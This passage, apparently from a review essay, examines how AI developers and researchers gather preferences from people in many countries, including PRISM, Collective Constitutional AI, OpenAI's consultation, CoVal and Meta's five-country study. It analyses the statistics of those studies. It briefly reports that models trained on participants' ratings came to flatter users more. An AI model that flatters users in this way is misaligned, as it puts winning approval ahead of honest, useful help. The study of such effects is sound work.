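Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale read what all 1,500 participants had written about how AI should behave and classified the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, at 49%, followed by friendliness and support, at 23%.

The same people gave accuracy a very high score when the survey asked about it directly, so these figures cannot show that half the participants don't care about truth. An open question measures what comes to mind, and people may not mention something they take for granted. A rating scale tends to produce more agreement because it asks everyone about the value.

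The answers also show differences that a rating scale would hide. Some participants who wanted truthful AI asked for the consensus of experts, others for every side of an argument, and a few for unpopular views that they thought political correctness suppresses. An assistant cannot always satisfy all three groups. On whether AI should seem human, 131 participants were in favour, 76 were against and 22 had mixed feelings. Classifying such answers requires judgment, and two people who coded the same tenth of them agreed only moderately, scoring 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

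People with a postgraduate degree, who made up 16% of the sample, were 11 percentage points more likely than others to ask for truthfulness and 11 points less likely to ask for politeness. If they made up 5% instead, the share of participants asking for politeness would rise by only about one point (0.11 × 11.2 = 1.2). This estimate assumes that everyone without a postgraduate degree is alike, and PRISM has too few people with little schooling to test that. Latin American participants were 13 points less likely to mention truthfulness, but the analysis was exploratory and covered many differences, some of which will have arisen by chance.

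Two years after the original study, 530 of its participants returned for a second one, reported in *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). When shown what they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, although the share using AI every day had risen from 5% to 32%. This suggests that their written answers did not just reflect their mood at the time. However, nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not take part, and those who returned may have had steadier views or more interest in AI.

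The main experiment tested whether a model trained on everyone's ratings suits individuals. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was a standard Llama model from Meta. The second was the same model after further training on all PRISM ratings, and the third had also learnt from that participant's past ratings. The fourth received a written description of the participant.

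| Model | Chosen as best first answer | Rating compared with the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on pooled and individual ratings | 31.8% | +5.8 points |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 points |
| Standard model | 22.0% | |
| Given a written description | 17.7% | −3.6 points |

Learning about each person improved on pooled training by only about 1.5 points. Pooling contradictory preferences did not leave everyone worse off, though Kirk and colleagues had thought it might. People who disagree about values still seem to like many of the same things in an answer, such as length and specific detail.

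Participants may like some things that are bad for them. Training on the ratings made the models flatter people more and behave more like friends, and participants rewarded both. A sample that perfectly represented the world could have the same short-term tastes, so representative recruitment would not solve this problem.

### Judging offence and safety

Countries may differ more when annotators judge whether something is offensive or dangerous than when they choose between two polite answers. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) tested this in *D3CODE*, asking more than 4,000 annotators in 21 countries to judge the offensiveness of about 4,500 sentences. The annotators also answered questions about their moral values, including how much they care about loyalty, authority and purity. Judgments varied substantially between regions, and moral values accounted for part of the variation. D3CODE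 covers fewer countries than PRISM's headline count, but its annotators were spread across eight world regions, so it is much better suited to comparing regions.

In *DICES*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected safety ratings of chatbot conversations, including a set that annotators in both the United States and India rated. Many people rated each conversation, so researchers can see how opinion divides as well as what the majority thought. If an assistant's reply about religion seems safe to 60% of annotators in one country and 30% in the other, a pooled vote would record it as unsafe.

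Despite such differences, attempts to predict a person's ratings from age, gender, education and country have mostly failed. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, built models to predict how individual annotators would judge toxic content, and found that information about their social groups did not significantly improve the predictions. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, found that such traits explained less than 10% of the variation in the annotations they examined.

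The fourth model in PRISM-X fits this pattern. It received an average rating of 52 when its description of a participant contained only demographic facts, such as age, gender and employment, and 59 when the description also included a summary of the person's stated preferences and past conversations. The model trained on individual ratings scored 65. The comparison puts demographics at some disadvantage, because the models given descriptions also wrote shorter answers, and participants favoured long ones.

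People's preferences are also inconsistent, which limits how well any trait could predict them. In PRISM-X, participants rated and ranked the four models after each set of conversations, and they ranked their highest-rated model first only 69% of the time.

### Small effects on individuals, large effects on averages

A trait that barely helps to predict individuals' answers can still produce a large gap between groups. Suppose that 55% of annotators in one country prefer answer A, and 45% do in another. Guessing that each annotator shares their country's majority view would be right 55% of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin. Country explains 0.05² ÷ 0.25, or 1%, of the variation, a share called the cultural fixation index between the two groups. But if a company trained one assistant on each country's ratings, the formula for training predicts that the first would give answer A 88%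 of the time and the second 12%.

For two groups of equal size with an average of 50%, the share of variation explained is the square of the gap between them. A trait that explained 10% of the variation, the upper limit Hu and Collier give, could therefore separate the groups by as much as 32 points, with 66% in one and 34% in the other. Their finding is a good reason not to guess a person's views from their nationality, but it isn't evidence that annotators from different countries are interchangeable.

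Individual quirks make prediction difficult, but they largely cancel out in an average, as the individual mistakes of panel members do. To measure the group difference that remains, researchers need enough people in each group. If ratings vary as much within countries as PRISM's did on whether AI should reflect a person's values, the margin of error is about 8 points for the gap between South Africa (86 residents in the sample) and Mexico (67), and 19 points for the gap between Poland and Switzerland (14 each).

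For most pairs of countries in PRISM, chance alone could make the two appear to disagree. Recruiting only English speakers with computers could also hide a real disagreement, and neither a larger sample from Prolific nor weighting would reveal it.

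## Public consultations run for AI companies

Annotators' ratings show which answers they like, but the company still writes the rules its models should follow. Since 2023, several developers have asked members of the public what those rules should be. The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* describes an early consultation that the organisation ran with OpenAI in June 2023. A thousand Americans ranked statements about making AI safe, and OpenAI agreed to consider the results and respond to them.

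Public consultations run for AI companies often produce a list of points that participants agree on. If the organisers keep only those points, the list will look like a consensus however much participants disagreed about everything else.

### Voting on principles

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project let the public write the principles for a model trained with Anthropic's Constitutional AI method. They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region. They admitted only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it, because pilot studies without this filter drew many useless submissions. They did not expect the filter to bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But having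 both read about and discussed generative AI is a stricter test than having heard of ChatGPT, so the filter probably excluded most of the public.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The organisers wrote 21 statements to start the process. Participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. After the organisers removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive or irrelevant entries, 275 remained.

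The software then sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted. Each statement received a score for what Polis calls group-aware consensus:

score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

The organisers kept statements that scored at least 0.723, which requires about 85% support if the two groups agree equally. They chose this cut-off so that the public's list would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own list. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as training instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The final list had 75 principles.

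Multiplying each group's share of support protects the smaller group. Suppose group A contains 80% of participants and all of them support a statement, but only 70% of group B do. Overall support is 94%, but the score is only 0.70, so the statement fails. A minority spread across both groups has no such protection. If 5% of each group strongly object and everyone else agrees, the score is 0.90.

The filter removed most of the difficult choices. Huang and colleagues cite two opposed statements, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups, so the final list has no rule on which should take priority. The organisers had marked eight of their 21 starting statements as potentially controversial, including ones on free speech, democracy and the needs of marginalised communities. Of those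 eight, only the one about conspiracy theories has a clear counterpart in the final list, compared with ten of the other 13.

One of the missing statements was that AI should respect non-Western perspectives. Anthropic's own list had four principles about not offending people from non-Western or less industrialised societies. The public's list has no equivalent, and people in those societies had no vote on this.

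Huang and colleagues conclude that the public largely agrees on how chatbots should behave. The median score of 0.70, even before they applied the cut-off, gives this some support. However, many statements were as general as "AI should not lie", and the researchers acknowledge that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it.

The researchers trained one model on the public's list of principles, which most Americans accepted, and an otherwise identical model on Anthropic's list. The public's model showed less social bias in a standard test and performed about as well in language and mathematics. But on questions from American opinion surveys, it matched every political group's answers less closely, by two to three percentage points. The researchers think this happened because it declined to answer more often, probably as a result of the principles about impartiality.

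The same method would remove far more statements from a worldwide consultation. If the organisers used twenty countries as the groups and kept the cut-off of 0.723, a statement would need about 98% support in every country. A statement with 95% support in each would score only 0.36. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) warns that methods which select statements for their appeal across groups can present them as representative of everyone when they are not. For instance, each side may care most about something that the other side rejects, and neither concern will appear in the result.

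### What OpenAI's 80% measures

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a consultation with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and others lived in places such as Mexico, South Africa, the Netherlands, India, Kenya and Japan. All had to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. This requirement excluded most people in several of these countries. It may also have made the remaining participants' answers more alike, since Harzing found that students in different countries answered more similarly in English than in their native languages.

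Participants did not read the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. They saw between 5 and 20 invented requests on which people might reasonably want different answers, and ranked four answers to each. A model had written three of the answers to express different opinions, and OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied the fourth. (Researchers at Meta have studied how such a choice limits what people can express.)

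OpenAI then had one of its own models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, and OpenAI concluded that people largely agree with its rules.

The 80% figure compares people with a model's interpretation of a document, so it does not measure how far they agree with one another. Suppose it refers to choices between two answers. If everyone sided with the model on the same 80% of the choices and against it on the rest, the participants would agree with one another completely. But if, on each choice, 80% of them sided with it, two people drawn at random would agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

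The 80% average is also weak evidence of agreement between countries. If Americans made up a third of the participants and always agreed with the model, while everyone else agreed with it 70% of the time, the average would still be 80%. A country that supplied 5% of the participants could disagree with the model on every choice, and the average would still be about 80% if everyone else agreed with it 84% of the time.

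OpenAI also points out that GPT-5 Thinking had already learnt from data on human preferences. This probably influenced how it interpreted the Model Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect the model's knowledge of what people like rather than the content of the rules.

Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and expressing uncertainty. The largest gaps were on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The overall figure therefore depends on how many requests OpenAI wrote about each subject. If agreement were 90% on uncontroversial requests and 50% on controversial ones, the overall figure would be 80% if one request in four were controversial and 70% if half were.

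OpenAI used the gaps to look for changes to the Model Spec only where participants shared a preference, and left their disagreements for later research. It adopted some proposed changes, postponed others, and rejected others on principle or because they were impractical. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. The public can influence the rules but has no vote on them. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can suggest changes, and people from several parts of the company approve the final version.

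### CoVal and the criteria that survive

The participants had also said what a good answer to each request should do or avoid. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues published these criteria as a dataset in *CoVal* (January 2026). For each request, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to +10 ("do this"). They could also write and rate criteria of their own, which nobody else rated. After cleaning, the dataset contained 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria.

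On average, about 17 people responded to each request. If a third of them were American, about 11 came from the other 18 countries. Researchers could compare countries by combining many requests, but rarely from a single request.

CoVal has two versions. The full version keeps all usable criteria, including those that contradict one another. For the core version, a language model and human reviewers merged similar criteria, then kept up to four highly rated, compatible ones per request. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives in our participant pool".

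One request is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full version has one criterion for including the Islamic context of the practice and another for leaving out religious commentary unless the user wants it. The core version has neither, but it requires the answer to mention how polygyny affects gender equality.

In another request, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Under the core version's four criteria, the answer should encourage the parent to express unconditional love, keep a neutral tone without personal opinions, and provide conversation starters with a short script. It should also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally and socially legitimate as heterosexual ones.

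The last criterion takes a position on a question that divides countries. Jackson and Medvedev found that countries have moved further apart on whether homosexuality is justifiable. A parent who asks for help explaining "our beliefs" may hold the opposite view to the criterion's.

A reader of the core version cannot see this disagreement. Suppose 17 people rated the criterion, and 12 gave it +8 while 5 gave it −8. Its average would be +3.3, enough for inclusion if the competing criteria scored lower. All five opponents could live in the same two countries, and the core version would not show this. A company may have good reasons to adopt the criterion anyway, such as protecting a gay child from rejection, but it could not justify the choice by claiming that people everywhere agree.

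The criterion is also difficult to apply. Hitzig and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-5 and judged that both met it, but the chat version never said that the relationships are equally legitimate. It left a blank for the family's beliefs and advised respect for people who differ.

The researchers ran a second study to test whether the criteria predict people's preferences more generally. They brought back 685 of the original participants and recruited 297 new ones from 31 countries. Participants saw requests drawn from a set of 140 and ranked three answers to each. One was the answer the original participants had liked best. The other two were rewritten versions, one revised to meet the criteria and the other only to improve general helpfulness and clarity.

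When two answers had different scores, participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The result was similar for new and returning participants, and for the full and core versions. The criteria therefore help predict the preferences of people who did not write them.

This does not show that the criteria are valid in all 31 countries. There were fewer than ten new participants per country on average, and a pooled result can hide countries where the criteria predict wrongly more often than not. If the prediction were right 64% of the time for five-sixths of participants and 40% of the time for the rest, the overall figure would still be 60%. The result also covers all the criteria together, so practical ones, such as providing a script or citing evidence, could account for most of the success while the moral ones contributed little.

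### The Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project also runs the Global Dialogues, a repeated survey on AI. Each of the first seven rounds recruited about 1,000 people online in some 50 to 70 countries, with help from Prolific, the website that supplied PRISM's participants. One round, announced in the organization's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, was about AI systems that act on people's behalf.

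Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, measured how closely these samples resemble the world's population. Hadfield works at the Collective Intelligence Project, so the organisers deserve credit for publishing results that are not flattering. The index is calculated as:

index = 1 − ½ × (sum of the differences between each category's share of the sample and its share of the population)

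All differences count as positive, and a score of 1 means a perfect match. On average, the seven rounds scored 0.99 for gender but 0.60 for country, so about 40% of participants would have to live in a different country for the sample to match the world. The average score was 0.42 for categories that combined country with urban or rural residence. With so many categories, even an ideally chosen sample of 1,000 could reach only about 0.95.

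Weighting can correct these shares, but the result depends heavily on a small number of people. If half the population is rural but only 50 of 1,000 participants are, each rural answer must count ten times as much as it otherwise would, and the weighted result is only as precise as a random sample of about 190 people. For the Global Dialogues, Hadfield and Konya estimate that an average round is as precise as a random sample of 189 people after weighting by country, gender and age, and about 96 after weighting by country and urban or rural residence. A random sample of 96 has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

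Comparisons between countries are even less precise. A round with 1,000 people in 60 countries averages about 17 people per country, so the gap between two countries has a margin of error of about 34 points. Rounds that asked the same question could be combined, though opinions may change between rounds.

The index also omits education, internet access and language, so a sample of only graduates could receive a perfect score.

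### Asking people after they have discussed the question

The consultations described so far record people's opinions with little or no discussion. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab uses deliberative polling, in which participants answer a survey, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the subject in small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on a weekend forum that the lab ran with Meta in October 2023 about how chatbots should treat their users.

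YouGov, a polling company, interviewed about 16,300 members of its opt-in panels in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. About a third were interested in taking part, and 1,545 (9.4% of those interviewed) did. A control group of another 1,108 people answered both surveys without joining the discussions. Participants in each country met separately and spoke their own language, so people who knew no English could take part.

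Chang and colleagues call the samples highly representative, and they weighted them to match each country's population on characteristics such as age, gender and education. But this weighting cannot remove other differences between people who gave up a weekend to discuss chatbots and those who declined. About 60% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar. Seven months earlier, only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, according to the poll that Huang and colleagues cite. ChatGPT's growing popularity explains some of the difference, but the forum probably also attracted people with an unusual interest in AI.

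The table gives the share of participants in favour of each of five proposals before and after the discussions. The gap is the difference between the most and least supportive countries, calculated before rounding.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed users may use chatbots as they like, including for romance | 38% → 38% | 26% → 37% | 30% → 37% | 37% → 37% | 12 → 1 |
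| Chatbots meant for information should be predictable | 71% → 76% | 63% → 75% | 70% → 75% | 71% → 76% | 8 → 1 |
| Chatbots should use people's online activity to personalise answers | 70% → 65% | 33% → 32% | 57% → 59% | 47% → 43% | 37 → 33 |
| Chatbots should be humanlike | 48% → 48% | 42% → 40% | 38% → 54% | 39% → 43% | 10 → 14 |
| Chatbots with an entertaining personality should not answer questions outside it | 42% → 48% | 41% → 49% | 41% → 56% | 43% → 58% | 2 → 10 |

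Discussion did not reliably bring the countries' views closer together. The gap between countries narrowed on 17 of the 26 questions that participants answered on a scale from opposition to support, and widened on the other 9. The average gap fell only from 12.6 points to 11.2. Even if the four countries held identical views, samples of this size would produce an average gap of about 5 points by chance.

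Participants talked only to people from their own country, so those in different countries could not have persuaded each other. Where the countries' views converged, participants may have responded similarly to the briefing materials and the experts. The share who thought AI has a positive impact rose in all four countries, by 4 to 9 points. An advisory committee had checked the forum's materials, but even accurate materials can move opinion through their choice of examples. Comparing several sets of materials would show how much of the convergence depends on them.

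Some of the changes seem to reflect undecided people forming an opinion rather than people changing their minds. In Germany, support for unrestricted use of chatbots by informed users rose by 11.5 points, while opposition stayed at about 50% and the share answering "don't know" fell by 8.7 points. The earlier gap between Germany and Brazil was therefore partly due to more Germans being undecided. These are net figures, so some people may have changed sides without affecting the totals.

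Discussion can also reveal disagreement where a survey alone would show consensus. Before discussion, between 41% and 43% of people in every country wanted entertaining chatbots to keep to their role, but nearly a quarter of Americans and a fifth of Germans had no opinion. After it, fewer people in both countries were undecided. In the United States, support had risen by 16 points and opposition had fallen slightly, while in Germany support and opposition had each risen by 7 or 8 points.

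The forum also asked how often a chatbot should tell users that it is a chatbot. After the discussions, no more than 5% of participants in any of the four countries thought it never needed to. Participants disagreed about the frequency, and differences between countries grew on one option, a reminder with every answer. Support for this fell from 34% to 19% in the United States and from 22% to 6% in Spain, but hardly changed in Brazil, where it was 27% afterwards. A company would still have to decide whether its chatbot should disclose what it is once or repeatedly.

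Results like these describe what people would think if they had spent a weekend learning about chatbots. In Germany, Spain and the United States, the share of participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" rose by 16 to 21 percentage points. Informed opinions may be a better basis for rules, particularly when first reactions ignore a serious risk. But most people have not attended a forum, so a company that follows the participants' final views may still surprise or annoy its users.

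Companies have continued to use the method. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a November 2025 forum with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. The 503 participants, in the United States and India, discussed AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks for users. They were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks and more cautious about medical and financial ones, but became more open to these if users had to approve an action before it was final. If each country supplied half the participants, gaps of up to about 9 percentage points between the countries' results could be due to chance.

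According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, participants in both the United States and India preferred agents adapted to a user's culture over standardised ones. They wanted agents to ask users about their preferences rather than infer them from location or language. This agreement between the two countries is an argument against giving everyone the same agent.

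## Meta's five-country study: how the answers on offer limit what people can say

When people rate AI answers, they usually choose from a short list of candidate responses written by one or more models. If the candidates are all much alike, even a perfect sample of the world's population cannot show that people disagree.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026), a study by researchers mostly at Meta, gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one about healing taking time. If all four candidate replies are secular, a believer has to choose one of them, and the data won't show that she wanted something else.

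The replies on offer can greatly affect a comparison between countries. As a hypothetical example, suppose that every list includes a secular reply, and that 70% of people in country A and 30% in country B choose a religious reply whenever the list includes one. Suppose also that both samples represent their populations perfectly.

| Lists that include a religious reply | Religious choices in A | Religious choices in B | Gap |
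|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| 60% | 42% | 18% | 24 points |
| 15% | 10.5% | 4.5% | 6 points |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

In the third row, about 90% of choices in A and even more in B are secular, which looks like a consensus in favour of secular AI. Weighting cannot correct this error because the right people answered. Researchers who knew which lists included a religious reply could recover the 40-point gap by analysing only those lists, but they would have to discard 85% of their data. They could not recover the gap if no list included a religious reply.

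### A survey with deliberately different answers

Zhang and colleagues began with an exploratory study of about 200 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants judged ready-made answers, described a better one if none suited them, and wrote their own answers to four more requests. The researchers were considering four ways in which people's values might differ, and two of them stood out. Both come from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, who identified them as the main dimensions of variation in the World Values Survey:

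- **Traditional against secular-rational values.** Traditional values emphasise religion, family ties, authority and national pride. Secular-rational values give these less weight and put more on reason and individual autonomy.
- **Survival against self-expression values.** Survival values put economic and physical security first and tend to go with low trust and tolerance. Self-expression values emphasise equality, acceptance of foreigners and minorities, the environment and a say in decisions.

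For the main survey, YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each country. It matched each sample to the population on age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also on race. This is a considerable improvement on PRISM, whose British and American samples were not matched on education.

Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as how to change a flat tyre or who the Normans were, and chose the best of four answers to each. One was the ordinary answer of Meta's Llama 3.3 model. The researchers had the same model write more answers reflecting different values, then picked three by hand, one from each end of a dimension and a balanced one. The dimension was one of Inglehart and Welzel's for 70% of the requests, and gender roles or individualism for the rest. The Normans were "a mighty and noble people" in the traditional answer and "a historically contingent group of medieval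 social actors" in the secular-rational one.

A secular-rational choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5 and a traditional one 0. The participant's score was the average, so someone who chose two secular-rational answers, one balanced and one traditional would score 2.5 ÷ 4, or 0.625. The other dimension worked the same way, with 1 for self-expression and 0 for survival. The two scores placed each person on a square with four quadrants.

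The main scores leave out every choice of Llama's ordinary answer. That answer usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, so counting it would have given those values two places on the list. But Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The US scores therefore describe only the minority of choices in which people chose a different answer.

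### What the 41% counts

Every country had participants in all four quadrants, with the largest concentration near the middle. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models, including versions of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini from early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged each answer by comparing it with the balanced one that participants had seen. In English, nearly all the models scored in the quadrant that combines secular-rational and self-expression values. Their scores were slightly more spread out in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models scored closer to traditional and survival values.

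Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English answers align with only 41% of human preferences. They took the lowest score of any model on each of two dimensions, secular-rational values and self-expression, and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. This doesn't measure how many people liked the models' answers. An American who chose Llama's ordinary answer to most requests could still fall outside the 41% because of a few other choices.

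Each participant's few scored choices are a weak basis for a score. A participant saw about 14 requests on the two dimensions, or 7 on each if the researchers divided them evenly. After the ordinary answers are removed, the average American has fewer than three scored choices per dimension. If people with three scored choices on each dimension had picked at random among the three remaining answers, their scores would cluster around the middle and spread into every quadrant, much as the real ones did. About 40% of them would count as aligned with the models if the lowest model scores were exactly 0.5 (17/27 on each dimension, squared).

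The spread of participants' scores can't show how much their values differ, though participants did not necessarily choose at random. The models' scores are averages over every request, so chance spreads them far less, which explains some of the contrast between varied humans and uniform models. To separate stable values from noise, researchers could split each person's choices in half and check whether people who score as traditional on one half also do so on the other. The evidence that the models lean towards one quadrant is stronger, because random noise would not push nearly all of them in the same direction.

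Participants' choices also depend on how useful the answers are. For the flat tyre, the ordinary answer explained how to loosen the nuts and raise the car. The survival answer offered a step-by-step guide but didn't include one, and the self-expression answer suggested that changing a tyre could be meditative. Whatever her values, a participant might reject the last answer because she wants practical help with a flat tyre. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people may have judged the answers on other grounds.

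### Little difference between countries

The scores were distributed similarly in all five countries, and the two dimensions did not explain differences between them. This is surprising because Inglehart and Welzel developed the dimensions from a survey in which these dimensions clearly separate countries. Zhang and colleagues suggest that everyday requests bring out fewer of these differences than the survey's questions about God, abortion or national pride. If so, the disagreement that narrow candidates conceal on everyday subjects is mostly between people in the same country.

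There are at least two other possible reasons for the similarity between countries. The kind of noise described above would produce similar distributions everywhere, even if the countries' values differed. The samples may also be more alike than the populations. YouGov used opt-in panels in Brazil for Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots, and if it recruited the same way for this survey, people who rarely go online would be missing from the samples in both Brazil and India. Matching on education would not correct for this, because a villager with little schooling who answers online surveys may differ from neighbours who never use the internet.

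Language narrowed the Indian sample further. Participants could read the requests in Hindi or English, but not in Bengali, Tamil or any other Indian language. Half preferred English, although only a minority of Indians speak it. Given Harzing's findings about questionnaires in English, it would be useful to compare the answers of the Hindi and English halves.

### Why ordinary sampling leaves values out

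Developers usually collect candidate answers by running a model several times on the same request. The software picks each word partly at random, so the answers differ in wording, and a setting called temperature controls how much they differ. Zhang and colleagues found that raising the temperature did not reliably produce a wider range of values.

Meta's researchers measured coverage, which is how often a list of four candidate answers included at least one that expressed a given value. Averaged across models, only 15% of lists contained a traditional answer and 30% a survival-oriented one. If every answer had the same independent chance of being traditional, that chance would be about 4%, since 1 − 0.96⁴ is roughly 0.15. A developer would then need about 23 candidates per request to find a traditional answer for 60% of requests, far more than a rater could sensibly be asked to compare.

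Their alternative, which they call negatively correlated sampling, makes the candidates depend on one another, so that including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. In practice, it needs only an instruction to a single model: "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The instruction does not mention religion, security or any other particular value.

| | Ordinary sampling | Negatively correlated sampling |
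|---|---|---|
| Lists with a traditional answer | 15% | 60% |
| Lists with a survival-oriented answer | 30% | 53% |

One of the test requests was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" Under ordinary sampling, all four of GPT-4o's answers began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. Under the new instruction, one answer proposed talking through the task instead, another recommended working on it for five minutes, and a third said that life isn't all about productivity. Only the second set gave people who think a chatbot should encourage hard work an answer that matched their view.

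Even so, 40% of the lists had no traditional answer. The variety also depends on what the model treats as diverse values, which may be caricatures or omit views that are rare in its training data. People could correct this by writing their own answers, as they did in the exploratory study.

Deliberately varied answers can exaggerate disagreement. The researchers chose the survey's answers partly because they were clearly distinct, and a person with mild preferences still had to pick one. OpenAI's consultation also used deliberately different answers, so its results are less likely to hide disagreement, as a narrow list can, but more likely to exaggerate it. An option to say that two answers are equally good would reduce the exaggeration.

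### What training can learn from narrow candidates

If every candidate answer is secular, a rater who values tradition can choose a shorter or clearer one but not a more traditional one, so a reward model cannot learn that preference from the data.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with 6,071 opening requests from PRISM, keeping 608 for the final test. They prepared three versions of the data with different candidate answers: ordinary samples from Llama 3.3, PRISM's original answers from 21 older models, and negatively correlated samples from Llama 3.3. They had GPT-4o, rather than PRISM's participants, pick the answer that best expressed a particular value. This simulated a rater who always wants, for example, the most traditional answer.

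They then tried to teach two Llama models each of the four values by four methods. The simplest was to show the model ten examples of preferred answers. The others changed the model itself, by training it to imitate the preferred answers, to favour them over the rejected ones, or to earn rewards from the judge. GPT-4o then compared each adapted model's answers with those of the original. A win rate of 50% means the model had not moved towards the value. The table gives the larger model's results after training to favour preferred answers over rejected ones.

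| Value to be learnt | Ordinary samples from one model | PRISM's answers from 21 models | Negatively correlated samples from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |

With PRISM's answers, the win rate never exceeded 65% for any value, method or model. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a failure to learn the values. That is slightly too strong for survival values, where several results were above 60%. But having 21 models write the candidate answers clearly helped much less than asking one model for variety. PRISM deliberately recruited people from many places, but the answers it offered them would have hidden much of any disagreement on these dimensions.

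Negatively correlated samples gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model. The exception was steering the smaller model towards survival values with examples alone, where PRISM's answers did better. Varied answers also helped teach the models secular-rational and self-expression values, which they already favoured, because a rater who wants a secular answer cannot show that preference when all four answers are equally secular.

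In one stranger failure, the models ended up answering "no" to almost everything. This happened when the researchers used rewards to push models towards traditional or survival values with PRISM's answers, and set too small a penalty for departing from the original model.

GPT-4o both chose the training answers and judged the results, so its mistakes could affect both. On 120 comparisons that the researchers labelled by hand, it was 86% accurate on traditional against secular-rational values and 78% accurate on survival against self-expression. The researchers reply that they only wanted to know whether training could recover the judge's preferences, whatever those were. This is a good defence of the finding that a narrow range of candidate answers hampers learning, but it does not show that real people with traditional values would prefer the adapted models. Real raters are also less consistent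 than a judge instructed to apply one value every time. The researchers accept that they have shown the benefit of more varied answers only for these two dimensions.

### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used the new method to build a public dataset called Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests, so researchers can study how opinions on the same request differ. In most earlier datasets, including PRISM, only one person rated each request.

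The annotators were a separate group from the people YouGov surveyed. A data-labelling company hired them for $28 to $90 an hour, and they all needed some English to read the instructions. The researchers wanted the annotators to resemble each country's users of generative AI, who in most places are younger and better educated than the general population. Even this was difficult. Many people over 55 needed help by video call to use the software, and 69% of the Indian annotators were men.

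The researchers therefore selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. They had also meant to balance education but could not, and they warn against treating the subset as fully representative. In each country, 71% to 79% of the subset had completed post-secondary education. India's figure was 74%, almost the same as that of the United States, although graduates are a small minority of Indian adults. Comparing these annotators could therefore misstate how much the two countries differ, however varied the candidate answers are.

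The choice of requests also limits what the dataset can show about agreement between countries. The researchers supplied the opening request in about 69% of the conversations. A model drafted these requests, and the researchers had told it to avoid politics, physical and mental health, hate speech and human rights. Annotators could raise such subjects in their own requests, but usually no one else judged the same answers.

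The dataset records most annotators' education, so researchers can look for its effects within a country. In India, they could compare graduates with about 180 people who have no more than secondary education, but there are only about 55 such people in the United States and 33 in France.

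## National opinion polls on AI, and the people who have no opinion

The answers of annotators and volunteers cannot show how far these people differ from the public. National opinion polls provide a check, because pollsters try to reach every kind of adult in a country, including people who never go online and have no interest in AI. For example, a survey of AI experts alone would have overstated the American public's optimism about AI in medical care. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, reports that 84% of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive impact on medical care over the next 20 years, compared with 44% of the public.

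Three large international polls on AI appeared in 2026. Pew Research Center, an American research institute, surveyed 37 countries. The polling company Gallup, working with Microsoft, surveyed a partly different set of 37. The market research company Ipsos covered 32 countries in its yearly AI Monitor.

### How pollsters find people

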